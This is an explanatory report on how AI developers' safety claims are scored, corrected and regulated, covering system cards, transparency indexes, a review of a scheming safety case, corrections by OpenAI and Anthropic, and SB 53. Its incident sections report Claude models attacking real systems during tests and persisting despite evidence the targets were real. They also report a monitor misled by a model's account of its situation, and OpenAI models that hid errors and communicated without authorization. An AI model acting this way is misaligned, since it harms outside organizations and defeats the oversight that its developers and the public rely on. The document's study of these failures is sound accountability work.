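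Readers of a safety report can't tell whether the scores are accurate, whether the developer left out other tests it ran, or how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities. That effort can greatly change a result. When outside researchers let a model reason step by step and use tools on one of Meta's hacking tests, the score rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman admits that he cherry-picked such examples, because there is too little public information for a systematic analysis. His claim that developers generally report scores well below their models' true abilities is plausible, but a few cases can't establish it.

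Outside evaluators' reports also have gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for a standard reporting format, found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Readers cannot detect some errors from a report alone, such as the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey.

### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

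In October 2025, Reed and colleagues compared the same three developers more systematically. They used STREAM, a checklist all three researchers had helped write for reporting chemical and biological tests. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the developer built and graded the test, how it elicited the model's abilities, how well the model and human experts did, and how the developer interpreted the results. Each test earns no, partial or full credit on each criterion that applies to it.

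Three researchers scored the system cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored independently, then all three settled disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. They invited the companies to object before finalizing the scores.

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for its long questions about biological threats. Anthropic met 11 of 23 for its best-reported test, and Google DeepMind met 5 of 19. A developer that combined the best reporting from all three cards would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met 8, so developers could make much of the improvement just by adopting what their competitors already do.

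No developer met the other seven. None printed a sample question, described its elicitation in full or stated concretely which results would have led to a different conclusion. Stein-Perlman had already complained about the last gap. Reed and colleagues found it independently using written criteria, which makes his complaint more credible.

Outside reviewers could easily fill some gaps in the reports. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues looked up experts' scores on the same six tests and found that the model beat experts on three and might have equaled them on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so the comparison on that test favors the model. Other gaps need the developer's help. Anthropic reported results from 33 private questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers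 can't tell whether the questions required simple facts or planning. Anthropic could have made this clear by publishing one question with the sensitive words removed.

Three cards from a few months of 2025 can't represent the industry, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed.

### Points for disclosure

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) graded 13 companies on 100 questions about what each company discloses, from training data to whistleblower protection, with one point for each adequate answer. Two researchers scored every question independently and agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions. Two people awarding points at random, at the same overall rate, would agree a little over half the time. Each company then saw its draft score and had a week to respond.

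The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their AI models, and the average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Twelve companies published tests of what their main model could do, but only four published tests of its risks when they released it, and three published evidence that their safeguards worked. Only IBM released enough material for outsiders to reproduce its risk tests.

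The index measures disclosure, not whether a policy is good or a claim is true. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the index, gives OpenAI a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. OpenAI was also one of the four companies that earned credit for publishing risk tests, in its case for o3, but Stein-Perlman thought those tests did not support OpenAI's conclusion. Both judgments can be right, because OpenAI published its results without explaining what they meant. Similarly, a customer can infer from IBM's score of 95 that the company is open, but not that its safety claims are sound.

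The Future of Life Institute tries to judge companies' conduct as well as their openness. For its summer 2026 index, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the area grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment |
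|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F |

Risk assessment is the area closest to the claims in a system card, but it makes up only a sixth of the overall grade. If Anthropic had earned an A there, its overall grade would have risen only to B-. Some other indicators, such as a company's military work or whether it answered the institute's own survey, have little to do with evidence. The overall grade may help someone choose which company to trust, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular claim is true.

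The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Its introduction repeats Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities, again without the condition.

### Four months of work on one safety case

For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing a single published safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. In it, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human to cause such harm, and that Gemini had not shown both in tests.

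The six reviewers first read the case separately, to avoid groupthink. They then mapped out ways the model might cause harm, looked for counterexamples and judged how strongly the evidence supported each claim. They praised Google DeepMind for being unusually explicit about its reasoning, which made a detailed critique possible.

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed. They found only weak support for the claim that matters, which is that Gemini lacked the abilities in real use. They gave these verdicts in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

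Barrett and colleagues also challenged the idea that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital cost over $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither incident required concealment. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to Google DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because it fell below Barrett and colleagues' own threshold of $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Accidents also don't prove that a clumsy schemer could deliberately cause such harm without being caught. But Google DeepMind had supported its claim with little more than a comparison between AI models and employees.

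The reviewers had to decide for themselves what counted as severe harm because Google DeepMind had not defined it in the safety case. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by Google DeepMind alone or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the company had relied on the safety case when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged the safety case by the standard for a release decision, which is too harsh if Google DeepMind meant it as exploratory research. A few questions to the company might have settled this, but the reviewers had little contact with it beyond getting one early clarification and letting it comment on their draft.

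### Whether scores change what developers publish

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including a promise to protect their models' weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. Wan and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' finding that, by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing about how they were keeping this promise. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the transparency index had described their security measures, and Wan and colleagues say some did so because of the index. The two groups of companies differ, and describing a security measure doesn't prove that it exists. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that scoring can get developers to publish more.

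Personal contact with the companies seems to help. For the 2024 edition, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, their responses to the draft scores raised the average score by nearly ten points, about a quarter of the final average.

Gains in openness don't always last. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Changes to the index may explain most of that fall, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the team made several others stricter. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The number of companies willing to prepare their own reports for the index fell from 14 to 7.

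Changes in the Future of Life Institute's grades are just as hard to interpret. Meta's grade improved after it published a more detailed safety framework, but the institute notes that several companies published such frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and Europe. Those deadlines seem a likelier motive than a D grade from the institute. The institute also added two indicators and a new expert between editions, which could have affected the grades.

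Meta's hacking tests show how a developer can respond to criticism by disclosing a problem without fixing it. In a later version, Meta listed the lack of tools and step-by-step reasoning as a limitation but kept the same method, according to Stein-Perlman's *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025).

There seems to be no public example of a developer revising a system card because of Stein-Perlman's post or the STREAM comparison. Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not expect test results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions. Scoring that depends on one person can also easily stop. When the Future of Life Institute published its summer index in July 2026, it gave September 2025 as the last update of both his websites.

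### Bias, box-ticking and penalties for candor

Every scorer brings some bias. Reed and colleagues graded companies against a standard of their own. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI policy, chooses both the indicators and the experts, one of whom leads a group that advocates AI regulation. Wan and colleagues warn that their US-based team may have judged Chinese companies by Western assumptions. The best protection is to publish the reason for each score, as Reed and colleagues did, so that companies and readers can dispute it. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed.

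Scoring also rewards box-ticking. All 13 companies in the transparency index earned points for publishing their terms of use and a log of changes. A developer could collect dozens of such points without supporting any safety claim. Wan and colleagues tried to reduce this by refusing credit for empty answers, such as describing a language model's capability as "text generation". But tightening a criterion makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

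A more serious problem is that critics can only criticize what a company publishes. Stein-Perlman criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at length, but mentioned Meta's and Amazon's latest models only in a footnote because neither company had shared its results. Barrett and colleagues worry that their review could discourage developers from publishing safety cases. An index avoids this problem by giving no points to companies that don't publish, but only if it includes them. Wan and colleagues scored six companies that had not submitted a report, but Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part and received no score.

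AI agents may be making it easier to score companies that don't provide information themselves. Wan and colleagues had an agent search for public information on the six companies. For five of them, the agent found relevant material that the human team had missed on more indicators than the team found material that the agent had missed. The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts still had to check everything it found.

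## Corrections and withdrawals by OpenAI and Anthropic

Outside scorers can show that a claim is too strong, but only the developer can change the document that makes it. OpenAI and Anthropic each made such changes several times between October 2025 and October 2026. Some of the errors had overstated their models' capabilities, and others their safety. The companies differed in how much of the original wording they kept available to readers.

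### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of them still unsolved. Thomas Bloom lists them on a website and marks a problem "open" if he doesn't know of a solution. On October 17, 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted about GPT-5's work on the list, according to Mein-MMO's *AI seemed to have found "solutions for ten previously unsolved problems"*. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sellke described ten problems that were "listed as open", and that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then made the stronger claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

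Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune (2025) reported on October 20. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding published solutions to the problems that Bloom had not known about, but it had not produced ten new proofs.

Weil deleted the post, but The Decoder notes that other OpenAI researchers had repeated the claim, and the deletion did nothing to correct their statements. It also removed the place where readers would look for a correction. Weil's exact words survive because other people copied them.

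### Three withdrawn manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. Less than 24 hours later it withdrew three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error, such as a plus where a minus belongs, had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. It is not clear who found the error.

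A Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), adds that OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper and revised 14 others. Some revisions repaired a proof, and one only updated a citation. OpenAI changed or withdrew 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) within three days. The share with errors could be higher, because nobody can check that much mathematics in three days.

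OpenAI announced the withdrawals in a public history file alongside the manuscripts on GitHub. The site normally keeps every earlier version of a file, so readers can usually still find the old text. A spokesperson said that OpenAI corrects errors where it can and withdraws a paper where it can't. That is a sensible rule for a proof, because a proof with a gap nobody can fill doesn't establish its result. The rule is harder to apply to a safety claim, because a developer that withdraws its conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold also has to decide what to do about the model, which people may already be using.

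OpenAI had been vaguer two months earlier, when experts accused it of research misconduct over other mathematical results. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company would make "small updates" to the paper that week (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). That phrase could mean fixing a typing error or conceding the critics' point.

### The speed of a cyberattack

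In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which, by its account, Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to do most of the work. Anthropic originally wrote that the AI made "thousands of requests per second". The next day, the company changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and printed both versions in a dated note at the bottom of the page.

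The first phrase describes a speed and the second mostly describes a total. If "multiple" means about five, the original overstated the speed by a factor of at least 400. Anthropic's broader point, that human hackers could not have worked that fast, probably still holds. The note includes the old wording, so readers can judge this for themselves.

### Three cybersecurity incidents, then four

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations during hacking tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. It began the review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

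Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on September 9. It dated from January, so the count and the date of the earliest incident had been wrong for 41 days. The company had used an AI agent for the first search because there were so many transcripts, and the agent had missed a set that also involved internet access. Anthropic found that set itself in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an outside investigation.

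Anthropic then ran a much larger search.

| | July search | Later search |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 141,006 test runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Coverage | Hacking tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet | All of one internal team's transcripts, many other tests, training environments and further logs |
| Method | A search by an AI agent | An automatic scan for signs of internet access, then a review by Claude of the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged |
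| Result | Three incidents | The same four incidents, and no others of similar or worse severity |

The second search was about 3,400 times as large as the first, but its wider coverage matters more, because the first search failed by leaving things out. The second search also found all four known incidents again, which is modest evidence that it would find unknown ones. A search with a 47% chance of catching each incident would catch all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

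Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, which is another reason for some caution. Anthropic tested a different Claude-based monitor on the incident involving Mythos 5, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. The large search did find this incident, so it doesn't fully share the weakness, but it could still have missed a similar one.

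Infosecurity Magazine reported that the larger search had found no cases beyond the four. It left out Anthropic's qualifier "of similar or worse severity", so its version also ruled out less severe cases, which Anthropic had not done.

Anthropic's statement "we found three" was true in July, and the company had promised to update the post if details changed. But it told readers little about what the 141,006 runs covered. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to the company on September 2, complaining that it had not fully answered his earlier questions. He asked which time period, models and kinds of test the runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. A full answer might have made it obvious that the count was provisional.

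The July post contained a more serious error. Anthropic had called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model), blaming mainly how people had set up the tests rather than how the models behaved. The company reasoned that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation.

By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had added two alignment problems to the company's explanation: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. On September 9, Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

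Anthropic had by then tested the July explanation. Researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when given clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's newest model also carried on in most of the reruns, although in July the company had been somewhat reassured that this model stopped once it realized its target was real.

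The July interpretation was an overclaim when Anthropic published it, because it relied on the models' own accounts. The company blamed its desire to disclose the incidents quickly. That was a good reason to publish the facts early, but Anthropic could have described the three break-ins just as quickly and said it did not yet know why the models had behaved that way.

As of September 9, the only update note on Anthropic's July post was about the name of a test. Unless Anthropic has since added another, readers who follow an old link to the post will still find three incidents and the abandoned explanation.

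Anthropic corrected the September post itself within a day. It had written that a malicious software package was online for about 90 minutes, but the actual time was less than an hour. It had also written that one model broke into several neighboring systems, but the model had entered only one. Anthropic published the old and new versions of both statements. Both mistakes had made the incidents look worse than they were. The July post had already listed the package's time online as roughly an hour, so comparing the two posts would have revealed the first mistake.

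### A risk rating revised six months later

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, which helps explain why nobody noticed for so long.

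In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from its models in this area as very low. In August, it wrote that the risk in February had been low rather than very low. The February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so Anthropic had examined the safeguards without checking whether they covered everyone. METR could not have caught this, because its reviews dealt with sabotage and automated research.

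Anthropic used a Claude model to search the old conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Raising the risk rating still makes sense, because the rating is about what could have happened, and that risk was higher than Anthropic had thought.

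The gap ended in April, so Anthropic had probably known about it for around four months before disclosing it publicly on August 14. During that time, the February report still contained a rating that the company had reason to doubt.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, calls the change a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Most news coverage led instead with the higher rating for misaligned models. That change sounds identical, but it reflected new incidents, whereas the revision for February meant that an earlier published judgment had been wrong.

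The blogger considers such labels the least interesting part of the report and the details of the incidents the most useful. The same seems true of corrections. Readers learn little from a change from "very low" to "low", but an outside expert can assess details such as the 133 million unfiltered exchanges and the 62 checked transcripts.

### OpenAI's reports of misaligned behavior

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six incidents under it, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). The incidents involved "unexpected or concerning" behavior, including models that hid errors. Separate incident reports let OpenAI publish what it learns after a release without waiting for the next model's system card. Anthropic had promised a similar process a week earlier, with clear criteria for what it would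 report and when.

Those criteria matter because the developer chooses what counts as an incident. Readers need to know whether the six incidents are everything OpenAI found or a small selection. The timing of disclosure also matters. Casar points out that, by OpenAI's account, one of its teams noticed in late May that its models were communicating without authorization, but nobody escalated it. OpenAI disclosed the resulting break-in at Hugging Face on July 21. A reporting deadline would have shortened that delay only if it started when an employee first saw something odd, rather than when managers recognized a problem.

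An incident report also has to name an earlier claim to correct it. For example, a system card might describe a model as honest about its mistakes, and the developer might later catch the model hiding one. Even if the incident report is completely candid, the system card will keep misleading readers until someone adds a note to it.

### Edits, logs, addenda and withdrawals

| First claim | Time until the change | How the developer changed it | What happened to the old wording |
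|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten unsolved Erdős problems | At most a few days | Weil deleted his post | Other people kept copies |
| Hackers' AI made thousands of requests per second | One day | Anthropic edited the page and added a note | Printed in the note |
| Three incidents, mostly an operational failure | 41 days | Anthropic published a new post | Discussed in the new post |
| Very low biological risk in February | Six months | Anthropic revised the rating in its next risk report | Identified as the earlier rating in the new report |
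| Three mathematical results | One day | OpenAI withdrew the manuscripts and explained why | Normally recoverable on GitHub |

The slowest corrections involved evidence that only the company could see. Mathematicians could check OpenAI's claims within hours, but no outsider could have discovered Anthropic's missing transcripts or disabled filters. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, though secrecy probably does slow corrections.

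A silent edit is the worst option because readers may not learn that anything changed. Outsiders can detect one only with a saved copy of the old page. In early 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic's website no longer included the voluntary commitments the company had made under the Biden administration. Anthropic had not announced the removal. It replied that it still stood by the commitments, which a one-line note would have made clear.

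A change log solves this problem for one document at a time. Anthropic (2026) lists the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy with the date each took effect and a redline, a copy that marks every deletion and insertion. The redline for the July 8 version, for example, shows exactly how the company redefined its threshold for AI-accelerated research, but a redline does not give the reasons for a change.

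Anthropic also archives old goals from its safety roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original February 2026 wording of a goal to build an internal method for breaking the company's own safeguards that matched everyone in its bug bounty program combined. It records that the company completed the goal on October 6 and removed it from the roadmap on October 19. Readers who doubt that the goal was met can compare the original wording with the result.

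OpenAI keeps a log for its mathematics manuscripts, and Google DeepMind lists dated versions of its safety framework. Each log covers a single policy or collection, so a company could keep every such log perfectly and still have no single place where readers could learn that it had changed a risk rating or an incident count.

An addendum leaves the original in place and adds new information, either on the same page or in a later document. It lets the developer explain itself at length, as Anthropic did in September, but a later document helps only the people who read it. When Anthropic's miscounted survey answer was discovered, METR (2026) avoided this problem by publishing its original and updated reviews together and telling readers which to consult first.

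Even a dated correction note can give too little detail. Scientific American added one to its article about OpenAI's mathematics, saying it had corrected its description of who co-authored a 2019 paper. Readers can tell from the note which fact changed, but not what the magazine originally wrote. The original wording hardly matters for a co-author's name, but it would matter for a risk rating, because someone may have relied on the old version.

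### How retracted papers stay in use

Scientists have decades of experience with corrections that don't reach people. A journal that retracts a paper tells readers to stop relying on it, but usually leaves the text online with a warning. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined about 13,000 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction, and found that only 5.4% mentioned the retraction. Some of the citing authors had probably finished writing before the retraction appeared, but that can't plausibly explain the nearly 95% of passages that didn't mention it.

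One reason is that existing copies stay unchanged. A researcher may have saved the paper years ago, or found an early version without a warning on another website. AI developers' claims also spread through copies, in news stories, slides and posts that nobody will go back and fix.

Correcting or withdrawing a claim quickly helps because fewer people have copied it by then. In a study cited by Science Chronicle (2025), the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints, which scientists post online before peer review, and 139 days for journal articles. Preprints may just be easier to withdraw. But anyone can also criticize a preprint publicly from the first day, and AI developers' documents are more like preprints than journal articles in this respect.

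Chatbots now repeat outdated claims too. The AI Incident Database describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases but advised caution in only three. The test was small and used GPT-4o, which newer models have surpassed. But even a much better model may repeat an outdated claim if the original page has no warning and the correction is on page 90 of another document.

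### What it costs to admit an error

A company might reasonably fear that corrections will damage its reputation. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu and colleagues (2013) studied how a retraction affected citations to a scientist's earlier papers, using closely matched papers by other people for comparison. The earlier papers received an average of 6.9% fewer citations a year than they otherwise would have, but this loss disappeared when the scientists had reported the error themselves.

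This suggests that readers treat an admission as a sign that the rest of someone's work is trustworthy. But scientists chose whether to report their errors, and those who had made honest mistakes were probably much more likely to do so than those who had invented data. Part of the difference may reflect the kind of error rather than the admission. Citations also measure trust among experts, whereas an AI company has to worry about customers, investors and politicians.

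The public reaction to Anthropic was mixed. Casar complained about what the company had left out of its answers. The Next Web put the 133 million exchanges in its headline, but also noted in the article that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. If other developers have similar gaps and keep quiet about them, they avoid the bad headlines that Anthropic got for its candor. Penalties for false statements could reduce that advantage, but only if someone discovers the gaps.

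OpenAI's experience in October is a little more encouraging. On the day it withdrew the three manuscripts, a group of professional mathematicians urged colleagues to stop working with the company, and the Fields medalist Terence Tao shared the group's statement. 金融界 reports that the group objected to OpenAI publishing more than 700 documents at once on work that mathematicians had not asked for; the sign error was apparently not the main grievance.

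### Writing a useful correction notice

The cases above suggest that readers need the old and new wording to see how large the error was, and the dates to work out whether they relied on the wrong version. They also need the cause, because a typing error affects one sentence, while a search that skipped transcripts casts doubt on everything based on it. Knowing who found the error helps them judge whether the company's own checks work. Finally, they need to know whether the main conclusion still holds.

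Here is an invented notice that Anthropic could have put at the top of its July post:

On September 9, 2026, Anthropic corrected a July 30 post that had reported three incidents, the earliest from April. The correction reported four, the earliest from January. Anthropic said its first search had missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, which it noticed while gathering transcripts for METR. It said a search of about 481 million transcripts had found no other incidents of similar or worse severity. Anthropic also revised its earlier view that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and that it now thought Claude's behavior was part of the problem. It explained this change in a new assessment and kept the original post available.

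The notice takes less than a minute to read and discloses only what Anthropic published anyway. It belongs on the original page because old links lead there. Anthropic would also have to add a shorter version to any other page that gives the count as three.

A correction can affect other claims. OpenAI had to withdraw two manuscripts whose arguments may have been sound, because both depended on a construction in a third. It should also have checked whether it could still report progress on 372 problems. A claims register could let a developer trace these connections in minutes, rather than rely on an employee to remember every place where the company used the faulty result.

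## Laws against misleading safety statements

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to correct a claim. Under a law against misleading statements, a court can penalize a developer for the original claim whether or not the developer corrects it. California has had such a law specifically for AI developers since January 2026, and regulators and investors can also use older laws on advertising and share sales.

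### What California's SB 53 prohibits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. The act defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

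Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

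The ban does not apply to statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes a claim that no test supports has acted in good faith, but probably not reasonably. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers added this exception late, in amendments that also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, so no outsider has to compare a developer's claims with its evidence.

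Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53; misled customers cannot. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. These developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. It is unclear whether a sentence that appears on ten web pages would count as one violation or ten. Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they break it.

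The attorney general may learn of an overclaim from an employee. It is illegal for a developer to punish staff who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a violation to the state. Such a report could expose a contradiction between a public claim and an internal document, which outsiders usually can't discover. But according to the California Legislature's analysis, the late amendments removed this protection for contractors. Other employees, such as a marketing writer who notices a deleted caveat, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

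### The test applied to an invented claim

Suppose a large developer writes on a launch page, "Our safeguards prevent Model X from helping anyone build a biological weapon." Its evidence is that 300 attempts to get past the safeguards failed. As calculated earlier, about 1% of attempts could still succeed.

SB 53 covers both the developer and the subject, since expert-level help with a biological weapon could foreseeably kill more than 50 people. The attorney general would have to show that the statement was materially false or misleading. "Prevent" implies much stronger evidence than 300 attempts can provide, even though the statement might be literally true if nobody has ever succeeded. Anyone judging the danger would care whether the success rate is zero or one in a hundred. That seems a decent case, although SB 53 does not define "materially" and no court appears to have interpreted the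 ban yet.

The developer's best defense would be the exception. If its safety team wrote the sentence and honestly thought that 300 failures were enough, a court might accept that as reasonable, particularly if other developers wrote similar things on similar evidence. If a system card published the same day gave the 1% limit, the developer could argue that readers had the accurate version, but the card would also prove that the developer knew about the limit. If the testers had emailed the marketing team to ask for a change to "prevent" and been refused, it would be very hard to call the statement reasonable.

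SB 53 deals mainly with overclaims that reassure. If the launch page instead said, "Model X finds more software bugs than any human expert," the overclaim might be just as large, but SB 53 would not cover this boast about ability unless the attorney general could connect it to catastrophic risk. The claim that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems was clearly outside the law.

### Complaints about OpenAI's releases

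The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it High for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

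OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

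Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. That seems right, since OpenAI wrote the rule and could have changed it. OpenAI did explain its interpretation in the report it released with the model, which makes it harder to argue that it concealed what it had done. But a company that is allowed to interpret its own ambiguous rule after testing a model can more easily choose an interpretation under which it complied.

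The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nearly ten months later, there is no public sign of an enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex, and the allegation remains untested.

In September, the Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had broken a commitment in its second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it had published in May to meet its legal obligations. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each category. But it published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It instead assessed them under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no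 category for loss of control.

OpenAI again said that it was confident in its compliance, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. This complaint looks stronger than the first because it depends less on interpretation. Under SB 53, a large developer releasing a model must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework. If OpenAI assigned the tiers, at least a summary of them should be public. If it didn't, it may have broken its own framework. OpenAI could perhaps argue that its older tests amounted to the same assessment, but this would be difficult to argue for a category that those tests did not include.

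SB 53 also applies to OpenAI's repeated statements that it complies, because they are statements about following its framework. If a court found that OpenAI had broken its own rules, the court might then have to decide whether the company had reasonably said it was complying.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its most serious known incident to the state. State officials said that the July break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). For most kinds of incident, the threshold requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The same late amendments that weakened the penalty had limited some categories to incidents that caused harm. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law before it passed, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen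 SB 53 after the hack*).

### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that made it more like California's SB 53. When the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety rules, and the state's attorney general will be able to sue them for false statements or missing reports. They will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted this difference when both laws were still bills. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office could matter more than New York's higher fines, because its staff would have the job of reading the developers' documents.

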